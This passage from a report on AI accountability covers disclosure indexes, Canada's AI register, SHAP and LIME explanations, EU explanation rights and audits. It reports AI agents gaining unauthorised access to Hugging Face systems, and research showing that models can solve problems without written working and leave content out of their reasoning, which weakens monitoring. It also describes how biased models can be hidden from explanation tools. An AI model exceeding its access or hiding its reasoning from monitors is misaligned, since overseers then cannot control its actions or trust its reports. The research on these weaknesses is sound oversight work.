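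For accountability, what the companies left out matters more than the average. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their model could do, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers. Only four evaluated risks before releasing their model and published the results when it came out. Wan and colleagues point out that companies can win customers by publishing capability results but could be sued over risk results.

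The index counts only public information, so a company with a low score may still have given a regulator a great deal in confidence. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone reads the documents a company has published.

### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Some governments publish AI registers, which are public lists of the AI systems their agencies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Canada's federal government released its first register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. It counts who used and built the systems, then codes the descriptions with a framework that covers algorithmic decision-making, bureaucratic processes and human discretion, and it treats omissions as findings too.

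The entries come from 42 organisations, although Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 24.4% of the entries do not specify the data involved. Entries rarely cover how staff learn to use a system or what they should do when it is wrong. Some describe a pilot whose results are still uncertain, but many do not mention error, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are inevitable.

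A tool for employees can still seriously affect outsiders. The border agency's SSAName3 flags high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller's lawyer could learn that the tool exists, but not whether a flag is advice or automatically triggers a search.

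Since 2019 Canada has required federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments in the register, and they cite an earlier count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public assessment. Some of the registered tools, such as translation software, may not need one. The lack of an entry named Chinook is harder to excuse, because the immigration department has used this widely criticized tool to process visa and permit applications. Applicants who search the register for Chinook will find nothing. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government left the tool out or listed it under another name.

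The researchers conclude that registers risk turning accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". That may be right, but the study supports a narrower conclusion. They examined descriptions of systems, not the systems themselves, so an entry that doesn't mention training does not prove that officers are untrained. The coding was interpretive, and they did not calculate how much the coders agreed. They also did not investigate whether journalists, members of parliament or lawyers had used the register, which we would need to know to judge the later links between disclosure and accountability.

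### Readers who can use the information

Transparency may contribute to accountability "when there are actors capable of processing the information", according to a review by Meijer quoted in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026). The refused loan applicant is probably not such an actor, at least not alone, because she knows about her own refusal but not how the bank treats others. A consumer organisation could compare the reports of several banks and hire a statistician. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* recommends such third parties as a bridge between people who experience harm and the experts who can analyse it.

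Without such help, disclosure can leave the applicant worse off. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that organisations can use transparency to shift accountability and burdens onto users, and even to hide information. For example, the bank could answer her complaint by referring her to the explanation on page 140 of its report.

### The public as a third party

Suppose a consumer organisation does read the report, finds a large unexplained gap between men and women, and alerts the regulator, which does nothing. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that a relationship between only an actor (here, the company) and a forum (the regulator) is inadequate in such cases. When a regulator relies on companies to assess themselves, its standards tend to shift towards the companies' priorities. They therefore want the affected public to be a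 third party, with access to the companies' assessments and the power to challenge both those assessments and the regulator's judgements, usually in court.

Bovens's definition gives the same result without amendment if we treat the regulator as an actor in a second accountability relation, with the public or a court as the forum. The proposal is useful mainly for its practical requirement that a law creating a regulator also specify who can challenge the regulator, and with what documents.

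Metcalf and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States, describe three barriers to such challenges. One is that developers do most of the documenting and can choose what to leave out. Developers also have a reason not to look for harm, because a company can be liable for failing to act on a known or foreseeable danger. Metcalf and colleagues call this "incentivized ignorance". A disclosure rule can't make a company disclose findings from a study it never did, so a duty to investigate has to come first.

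Another barrier is standing, the right to have a court hear one's case. In a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete and particular injury that has happened or is imminent, a causal link to the defendant, and a remedy that the court can order. But algorithmic harms often affect a whole group. If police arrest a man because of a false face match, he can sue over the arrest, but he has no legal way to get the biased training data rejected.

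Plaintiffs also need expert witnesses whose methods the court will accept, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the effects of many algorithms. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers claimed that YouTube had restricted their videos because of race. The court dismissed the discrimination claim for lack of evidence of intent. Metcalf and colleagues argue that, without documentation of how YouTube flagged videos, nobody could properly adjudicate the alleged harm.

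In environmental law, by contrast, opponents of a project can challenge the scope or methods of its impact assessment, or the decision to permit the project. Courts often decide such cases by checking whether officials followed the required procedures, so judges don't have to settle the underlying science. But opponents may win a more thorough assessment and still see the project go ahead unchanged.

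### Disclosure as a precondition

The reply to these criticisms is that disclosure is still necessary, even if it achieves little alone. The first *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) calls transparency a prerequisite for public accountability, because researchers who do not understand an industry's practices cannot describe its effects or propose improvements. It also concedes that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them.

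The cases above support the reply. A lack of documents hurt the YouTube plaintiffs. Das and colleagues could criticise the SSAName3 entry only because Canada had published it.

Accountability requires information to reach the forum, and a confidential audit can achieve that. Publication becomes necessary when the public has to check the regulator, since people cannot contest a judgement they know nothing about. Metcalf and colleagues would agree, as they want more documentation themselves. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a legislature with limited time should require more reports or give people stronger rights to act on the existing ones. Stronger rights seem the better choice where readers already have documents they cannot act on, as with parts of the Canadian register, but more disclosure has to come first where companies publish almost nothing about their training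 data.

### How record-keeping changes the work

The chain also assumes that the conduct on record would have been the same without the record. Chappidi and colleagues challenge this assumption with the concept of "accountability capture", which extends Philip Agre's work from the 1990s on computerised tracking. Agre observed that organisations have to rearrange work before computers can track it. He distinguished five phases, which one can apply to a bank that wants to record why loan officers overrule the credit model:

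1. **Analysis:** managers decide what counts as overruling the model.
2. **Articulation:** they reduce the possible reasons to a menu of six.
3. **Imposition:** officers can no longer close a case without choosing one.
4. **Instrumentation:** software logs each choice, and officers begin to adapt to the log.
5. **Elaboration:** auditors compare officers and managers revise the menu.

By the last phase, officers may have learned that nobody questions the reason "long-standing customer". The log then accurately shows which reason they selected, but it is poor evidence of why they approved the loan.

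Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software experience through the paid-research platform Prolific and surveyed 100 who had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had at most five years' experience. Of the 100, 87 said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some reported that colleagues had become more careful about documentation.

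Employees also changed their behaviour in 22% of the responses, sometimes for the better, but 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets before "reverting them back after audits are done", so an auditor at that company would have seen complete but false records.

Only 11% of the survey's respondents said that their organisation had received queries or challenges about its records from outside, whereas 74% said that it kept records to monitor or improve performance. These answers are consistent with the chain from disclosure to accountability often stopping after the first link, but they don't prove it. Some organisations may have had nothing worth querying, a developer may not hear about a regulator's letter, and the respondents were not a representative sample. The survey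 also cannot separate resistance to holding the company accountable from resistance to surveillance of its staff. A loan officer, for example, might reasonably want the company held accountable but object to being monitored.

### The costs of disclosure and tiered access

Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Google told the index team that figures for computing power, combined with other technical details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. Google might still lose something by doing the same, because the two companies sell different products to different customers.

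The security argument against disclosure is weaker for some kinds of information. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Disclosure can also harm privacy and competition. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), on the apps that assign trips to drivers, warns that published trip data could expose the locations of drivers and riders. It also raises the possibility that compulsory disclosure could make companies' pricing models converge and so reduce competition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) warns that companies may try to improve their transparency scores without sharing anything valuable. People can also game a system when they know its rules. If the bank publishes its one-page scorecard, an applicant can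 work out that claiming two years in the same job is worth 20 points.

The usual remedy is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different information under different conditions. For the bank, the tiers could look like this:

| Audience | Information | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her data, her score and the main reasons for refusal | Correct an error or complain |
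| Public | The model's purpose, approval rates by group and audit findings | Compare banks and alert a regulator |
| Independent auditor | Logs, test results and the model, under a confidentiality agreement | Test the model against a standard |
| Regulator | Any record it needs, and the right to question staff | Order changes or impose a fine |

The EU AI Act uses tiers for general-purpose models. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues write that the Act otherwise requires little public transparency. The accompanying code of practice encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation.

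Tiers reduce the drawbacks of disclosure, but somebody has to decide what goes into each one. If the bank decides, it can label an embarrassing test result confidential. The public also has to rely on the regulator to read the restricted files carefully, a dependence that worries Metcalf and colleagues. A partial solution would be to publish a list of the restricted records, the reasons for restricting them and the regulator's conclusions. A consumer organisation could then challenge a decision to withhold a test result without first seeing the result.

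### When publication has produced a response

Systematic evidence on when disclosure leads to accountability is scarce. *SoK* (2023), a review of log-based transparency technologies, cites Etzioni's view that little evidence supports transparency as an effective accountability mechanism. The known responses to disclosure came mostly when readers wanted something specific and could impose consequences on an organisation that ignored them.

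The index itself is an example, because its researchers name companies, score them against fixed criteria and contact them directly. In 2024, companies responded by disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This does not show that any company trained or released a model differently. The response also depended on companies choosing to cooperate, and the number submitting reports fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025.

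Business customers may have more leverage. In the 2025 index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask about training data and safeguards before they buy because building on someone else's model exposes them to risk. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the first group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

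A legal right can give the same leverage to people with little money. Ride-hailing workers used European data protection law to demand data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions from Uber and its competitor Ola. Metcalf and colleagues report that the workers won, and that the companies had to disclose the data and the logic behind its use. The workers knew what they wanted and had a court that could compel an answer. They won information, but they would still have to make another demand to change their pay or suspensions.

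According to *SoK*, transparency can also let people bypass corrupt official audits in countries without effective accountability rules. This is a good reason not to put everything in the regulator's tier. If the bank's regulator were corrupt, published approval rates would at least let a newspaper or a rival bank find the gap between men and women and make it an issue the government could not easily ignore.

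## Can explanations show why a system decided as it did?

Under tiered disclosure, the refused applicant would receive her score and the main reasons for her refusal. Somebody has to find those reasons first, and the bank may not understand the vendor's model much better than she does. Software can now produce a plausible reason for almost any output, but verifying that the reason is true is much harder.

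### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

A developer who wants explainable decisions can build a model simple enough to read, like the bank's one-page scorecard. Anyone can redo the scorecard's sum, so the explanation can't differ from the calculation. Alternatively, the developer can build a complicated model, such as a random forest, and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards, which researchers call post hoc explanation. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and no applicant could check that by hand.

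LIME and SHAP, two popular post hoc methods, require no knowledge of a model's inner workings. They alter the applicant's data many times, run the altered versions through the model, and estimate from the outputs how much each factor contributed. LIME does this by fitting a simple formula that imitates the model near her case. Let *f* be the model, *g* the simple formula, *x′* an altered version of her data, and π a weight that is larger for versions close to the original. LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

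$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the number of factors small. SHAP solves a problem of the same form, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, explain, but takes its weights from game theory.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions because post hoc explanations describe correlations, not the original computation. Her argument is strong when a readable model is accurate enough. But a readable model can still be unfair, for example if it deducts points for postcodes that stand in for ethnicity.

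### Dividing a score among its causes

SHAP gives each factor a number of points. Suppose the vendor uses a simple model that starts every applicant at 520 points, adds 3 for each €1,000 of yearly income, deducts 15 for each missed payment and adds 5 for each year in the current job. The bank approves anyone with at least 600 points. The applicant has 520 + 90 − 60 + 30 = 580.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Difference in points |
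|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 4 | 1 | −45 |
| Years in job | 6 | 3 | +15 |
| Score | 580 | 640 | −60 |

The differences for the three factors are their Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Applied to a model, the value for factor *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

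Here *N* is the set of all factors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have values from a comparison population. The square bracket is the change in that average when we also fill in her value for *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

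For missed payments, there are four such groups. If we fill in missed payments first, the average score falls from 640 to 595. If we fill it in after income, the average falls from 610 to 565; after years in job, from 655 to 610; and after both, from 625 to 580. Each change is −45, so their weighted average is also −45.

The averaging matters only when factors interact. Suppose another model deducted 60 points from people who had both a low income and missed payments, and nobody in the comparison population had either. If we fill in income first, the score doesn't change until we add missed payments, which lower it by 60. In the opposite order, income lowers it by 60. The formula averages the two orders and assigns −30 to each factor. This is a fair way to split a joint effect, but it's a convention, because neither factor alone would have lowered the applicant's score.

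Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the comparison population. The choice of population therefore affects every number:

| Comparison population | Average score | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 640 | −30 | −45 | +15 | 580 |
| Applicants from her district | 590 | 0 | −30 | +20 | 580 |
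| Applicants with no missed payments | 680 | −45 | −60 | +5 | 580 |

In her district, the average applicant earns €30,000, has missed two payments and has had the same job for two years. Applicants with no missed payments on average earn €45,000 and have had their jobs for five years. The model and the applicant are the same in all three rows. An attribution is close to meaningless unless the comparison population is stated. A bank that would rather not discuss income, for example, could use the district comparison, in which income has no effect, and every number in its letter would be correct.

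### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. The 45-point penalty for missed payments is relative to the average applicant, who has missed one payment. Adding those 45 points back to this applicant's 580 gives 625, the score she would have had with one missed payment, which would have been enough for a loan. With no missed payments, she would have had 640.

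Two missed payments instead of four would also have been enough, giving her 610 points, but three would have left her at 595. She would also have got the loan with €7,000 more income (601 points) or four more years in her job (exactly 600). All of these counterfactuals are true, and none of them is *the* reason for the refusal.

Counterfactuals are short and give the applicant something to aim for, but they leave out most of how the model works. If she is told she needed "two fewer missed payments", she can't tell that income counted, or by how much. A counterfactual also doesn't guarantee her a loan later, since the vendor may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

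### How researchers test faithfulness

Anyone can check an attribution against the formula above, but for an opaque model there is no list of the true causes to compare it with, and different methods often contradict one another. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, used four methods to explain a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked a measure of family history as the most important factor, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP also treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes and LIME treated it as evidence for diabetes, so at most one of them can be right about how it affected the prediction.

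Despite such disagreements, researchers don't always test new explanation methods carefully. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed them, and a third of those papers evaluated their methods only anecdotally.

One of the two main kinds of existing test compares an explanation with a supposed correct answer, such as labels from human annotators or the weights of a simple model. But annotators may mark the features that a model should have used rather than those it did use, and a model can reach the same answers by other means. Rawal and colleagues use the term "Rashomon set" for models that make similar predictions in different ways. If two credit models refuse the same people, one because of missed payments and the other because of postcodes, their explanations should differ, but a test with a fixed correct answer would score the same explanation highest for both.

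Other tests change the factors that an explanation ranks highly and measure how far the output moves, which is closer to what faithfulness means. But the altered data may describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and how the model responds to them may have little to do with how it treats real applicants. A tester can also define the alterations to reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly, and that method will then get a perfect score.

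Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which uses only real data. It finds the cases most similar to the applicant's, comparing them only on the factors that the explanation ranks highest. The explanation scores well if the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the applicant.

AXE avoids impossible cases like the 20-year-old, but it measures how well a factor predicts a model's output, which is not quite the same as whether the factor caused it. If a model used only gender, and nearly all the women in the dataset worked part-time and nearly all the men full-time, working hours would predict the model's output almost as well as gender. AXE would then give a high score to an explanation that wrongly named working hours.

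### Biased models with innocent explanations

So far the errors have been accidental. In 2019 two groups of researchers showed that an organisation could produce misleading explanations on purpose.

Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to use a biased model and has to let a regulator test it from outside. They exploited the artificial data on which LIME and SHAP rely. Altered records look different from real ones, so a second model can learn to tell them apart. The researchers combined three parts:

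1. A biased model that decides solely on race or gender.
2. A harmless model that decides on an unrelated factor.
3. A detector that sends real people to the biased model and artificial records to the harmless one.

Real applicants therefore face discrimination, while the explanation method mostly examines the harmless model. The researchers tested this on data about 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS case, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the German data, the biased model used only gender, but LIME pointed to loan payments as a share of income in 91% of the test cases, and SHAP shifted away from gender in 85%. For the defendants and the communities, LIME ranked the unrelated factor above race in every test case.

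SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the harmless model used two unrelated factors, SHAP stopped ranking race as the most important factor in only 67% of cases for defendants and 71% for communities. The combined models built to fool SHAP agreed with the original biased model only 75% to 91% of the time, so the deception made them somewhat less biased in practice. A company trying to hide bias also has to anticipate which explanation method will be used, since the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

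An auditor could still expose such a scheme by comparing approval rates for men and women, because a model that approves only men has an approval rate of zero for women. The experiments are a good reason not to accept an explanation as proof of fairness, but they don't show that the discrimination is undetectable.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, left the biased model alone and searched for a flattering explanation of it. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, generates many short lists of if-then rules that imitate the model. It looks for lists with a low value of

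$$(1-\beta)\,\text{error} + \beta\,\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Here, error is the share of decisions the rules get wrong, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and *K* is the number of rules. The weights β and λ determine how much fairness and brevity count. The company can then choose the list that suits it best.

The task on US census data was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Among the people who, in the scenario, had demanded an explanation, the original model had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions about them but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On data about reoffending in Florida, the gap between racial groups was 17 points in the model and 8 in the rule list. The rule list agreed with only 74.8% of the model's decisions, so an auditor who compared the two would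 find that about a quarter did not match.

A complainant who sees only one decision and an explanation that fits it cannot tell whether the explanation was chosen to make the model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues also generated separate explanations for 2,634 women to whom the census model had given the unfavourable prediction. With a high weight on fairness, LaundryML produced for each woman a rule list that gave the same result as the model and showed no gender gap among similar people.

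### What later work found

Researchers have since made progress against particular manipulations. Rawal and colleagues introduced AXE in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) and repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the same three kinds of data. They report that AXE detected the manipulation every time. This is encouraging, but the attack was already known, and a company that expected AXE might design a different one.

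*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everybody can see a model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. The survey also cites a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist. Neither result rules out useful checks in practice.

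A bank may be able to mislead an applicant without giving a false explanation. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) consider a lender who selects a convenient counterfactual from several true ones in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. A woman of 30 with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000 has applied for a loan. The model would have approved her if she had been a man who earned €28,000, or if she had been 31, with a permanent contract and an income of €26,000.

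The lender has a rule that the best explanation is the one with the fewest changes. The explanation that includes gender has two changes and the other has three, so the rule requires the lender to reveal that gender mattered. But the lender can quietly switch to another respectable rule, which puts all factors on a common scale and picks the explanation with the smallest overall distance from the applicant's data. That distance is 1.044 for the explanation that includes gender and 1.025 for the one that omits it, so the lender can now leave gender out and present the explanation as the product of a neutral procedure.

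Hinns and colleagues studied whether an auditor could detect cherry-picked explanations with full, partial or no access to the procedure that generated them. They found detection "extremely limited in practice", even with full access. Explanations vary so much for innocent reasons that a deliberate choice often doesn't stand out. The researchers recommend reproducible and standardised procedures over attempts to detect cherry-picking afterwards. The bank could, for instance, set its ranking rule before it receives applications and record each change. It could then no longer pick a new rule for each complaint, though the rule itself might still be a bad one.

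### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can write their own explanations. Many produce a "chain of thought", a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. If the bank's loan officers use such a model to draft credit memos, they might read this text as a record of how the model reached its recommendation.

A language model computes each word by passing numbers through many layers, and its written reasoning is an output of this computation. The words feed into later steps, so they can contribute to the answer, much as notes on scrap paper help a person do a sum. But the written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced the result.

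*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the question or reordered the multiple-choice options. These changes could alter a model's answer without any corresponding change in its stated reasoning. The same paper lists several tests of whether the text matters:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning and see if it stays the same.
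- Insert an error into the reasoning and see if the answer changes.
- Rephrase the reasoning without altering its meaning.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same when an error is inserted into the model's written reasoning, or when the reasoning is replaced with filler, the model probably didn't need the text. These tests can't establish much more than that, because a model might describe the relevant factors correctly in reasoning it didn't need, or depend heavily on reasoning that leaves out a factor that also mattered.

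*Position* (2026), which proposes training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a more direct test. The tester changes the input factors that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implied. Suppose a credit memo recommends refusal "because of four missed payments". If the model still recommends refusal after the tester removes the missed payments, and nothing else in the file would justify refusal, then the missed payments were not the decisive reason. The paper suggests that developers could also use such tests in training to make the reasoning more faithful.

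Even imperfect reasoning from a model can help people watch for misconduct. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended, alongside other safety methods, reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. They warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

The warning now looks justified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. Its report of 2 December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about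 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. So if a step is missing from the text, that is no longer good evidence that the model didn't take it.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models in ordinary use leave content out without being asked.

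OpenAI's own research offers similar evidence. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Later training, including on text from other models, can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

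Interpretability research tries to avoid this dependence on the model's own account by studying the numbers inside the model. A researcher might look for an internal pattern that represents an applicant's gender in the model that drafts credit memos, suppress the pattern, and see whether the recommendations change. If they do, gender had some effect, even if the written reasoning didn't mention it. If they don't, gender may still have had an effect, because the model may represent it in another way that the researcher missed. The work also requires access to the model's internals, which the bank may not have. Everyday monitoring still relies partly on the model's written reasoning. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

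### What EU law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

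In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The court held that this amounts to "a genuine right to an explanation".

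The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and she must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it this way. For a credit profile, the court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

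The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible rule list from LaundryML would not satisfy the court if it misdescribed the model. But the ruling contains no method for choosing among several true counterfactuals. The lender in Hinns and colleagues' example could send the counterfactual that omits gender, and the applicant would have no obvious reason to object.

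She would also find it hard to check what she received. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have tested the agency's account against that list. The CJEU did not make these disclosures the standard. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access to trade secrets was incompatible with this approach.

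This arrangement seems sensible, since an authority can examine a formula that would mean little to most applicants. But the applicant then depends on someone else's willingness and skill, as with the confidential audits discussed earlier.

The ruling applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

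Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers a deployer's decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The applicant could therefore ask the bank for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR remains the main route for fully automated refusals.

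The start date of Article 86 is less clear. It is not among the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk were postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The GDPR right does not have this uncertainty, so it is the safer basis for a complaint until a court or the legislature settles the question.

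The Act does not specify how to produce a meaningful explanation either. Verma and colleagues point out that it contains no techniques or rules for achieving explainability in audits. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful to someone when it settles the questions she legitimately needs answered. On this reading, a list of Shapley values would not be meaningful to an applicant who wanted to know whether a person had looked at her file.

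### Does accountability require explainability?

Many writers treat explainability as a condition of accountability. They argue that an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, and that a bank can't explain its refusals if it can't explain its model.

Accountability in Bovens's sense does not require an explainable model, because the conduct that must be explained and justified is the bank's own. Suppose the bank uses a neural network that nobody can explain, and the regulator finds that it refuses women far more often than men with the same repayment history. The regulator asks the board why it bought the model, what tests it required and why it kept using the model after the first complaints. It finds the board's answers inadequate and fines the bank. The bank has explained and tried to justify its conduct, and has faced consequences, although the model remains opaque. The regulator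 could also treat the opacity as a failure in itself, because the bank chose to rely on something it could not explain.

Someone who wants to contest a particular decision still needs to know the reasons for it. The CJEU relied on this point when it wrote that people can't fully use their right to challenge a decision they can't understand. The fined bank also has to repair its model, which is difficult without knowing what causes the gap.

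Explanations may be needed more for agents that take many steps on their own. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability. They wrote after OpenAI's internal agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After such an incident, investigators want to know whether the cause was an instruction, a badly configured test or something the agent learned in training, because different people would be responsible for each. Logs of the agent's actions might settle the first two, but for the third, investigators would probably need to know something about how the agent reached its decisions.

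A faithful explanation accurately describes how a system reached a decision, but justifying the decision also requires a standard outside the system, such as the law, sound lending practice or fairness. "You had 580 points and needed 600" explains why a bank refused a loan, but it doesn't show why the bank set the limit at 600 or whether a missed payment should lower the score by 15 points. If a bank refused an applicant because she was a woman, telling her so would be a faithful explanation, but the refusal would still be discriminatory.

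The bank could also do much to justify its policy without being able to explain how the model produced any individual score. It might show that applicants who score below 600 default four times as often as others, that the pattern holds for both men and women, and that it reviews the limit every year. This evidence would not help an applicant whose record wrongly includes four missed payments by someone with the same name, because she needs an explanation of her own score to find the mistake.

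Explanations can also make accountability worse. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima and colleagues (2022) argue that post hoc explanations could make a system look like an agent that deserves blame, and so obscure its developers' responsibility. They also fear that explanations will give the impression that people subject to a decision had control over the result, leading others to blame them wrongly.

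The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often people assign blame this way, but the credit example illustrates the danger. "With two fewer missed payments, you would have got the loan" is true, but it makes the refusal sound like the applicant's own doing. Lenders are unlikely to offer the equally true counterfactual "With a limit of 580, you would have got the loan", because the bank chose the limit. Blame can also shift to a loan officer who sees a short explanation beside every score. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the bank can claim that the officer had the reasons on the screen and should have objected, even if the officer had two minutes per case and no authority to change the limit.

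## What makes a system auditable, and what can an audit establish?

An auditor has to examine a bank's records and talk to its staff to find out how long loan officers had for each case or how often they overruled the model, because an explanation of a score can't show either. An audit of this kind needs a criterion, evidence, access, independence and someone who must respond to the findings.

The bank and the auditor should settle the criterion before either sees any results. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) adapts methods for auditing information systems to machine learning, and proposes that both sides agree in advance on the standards, the documents to collect, the tests to run and the people to interview. Otherwise the bank could answer a bad result by disputing the test. But the agreed criterion may be poor, and a system can meet its specification because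 its developers chose an unsuitable measure of performance. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore let auditors add their own tests, although this makes audits harder to compare.

Auditors can rely on what a company discloses or gather evidence themselves through access to the system. If a bank reports that it approved 48% of the women who applied, the auditor has to trust that figure unless they can calculate it from the bank's database.

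Independence means the auditor has nothing to gain from a particular result. Someone, such as the bank's board or its regulator, must also have a duty to respond to the audit. Otherwise, the bank can ignore the report.

### Internal audits

In an internal audit, a company's own employees examine its system. In an external audit, outsiders do. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit that takes place while a product is still in development, so that the company can abandon it before it harms anyone. Most of them worked at Google. The audit has five stages:

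| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
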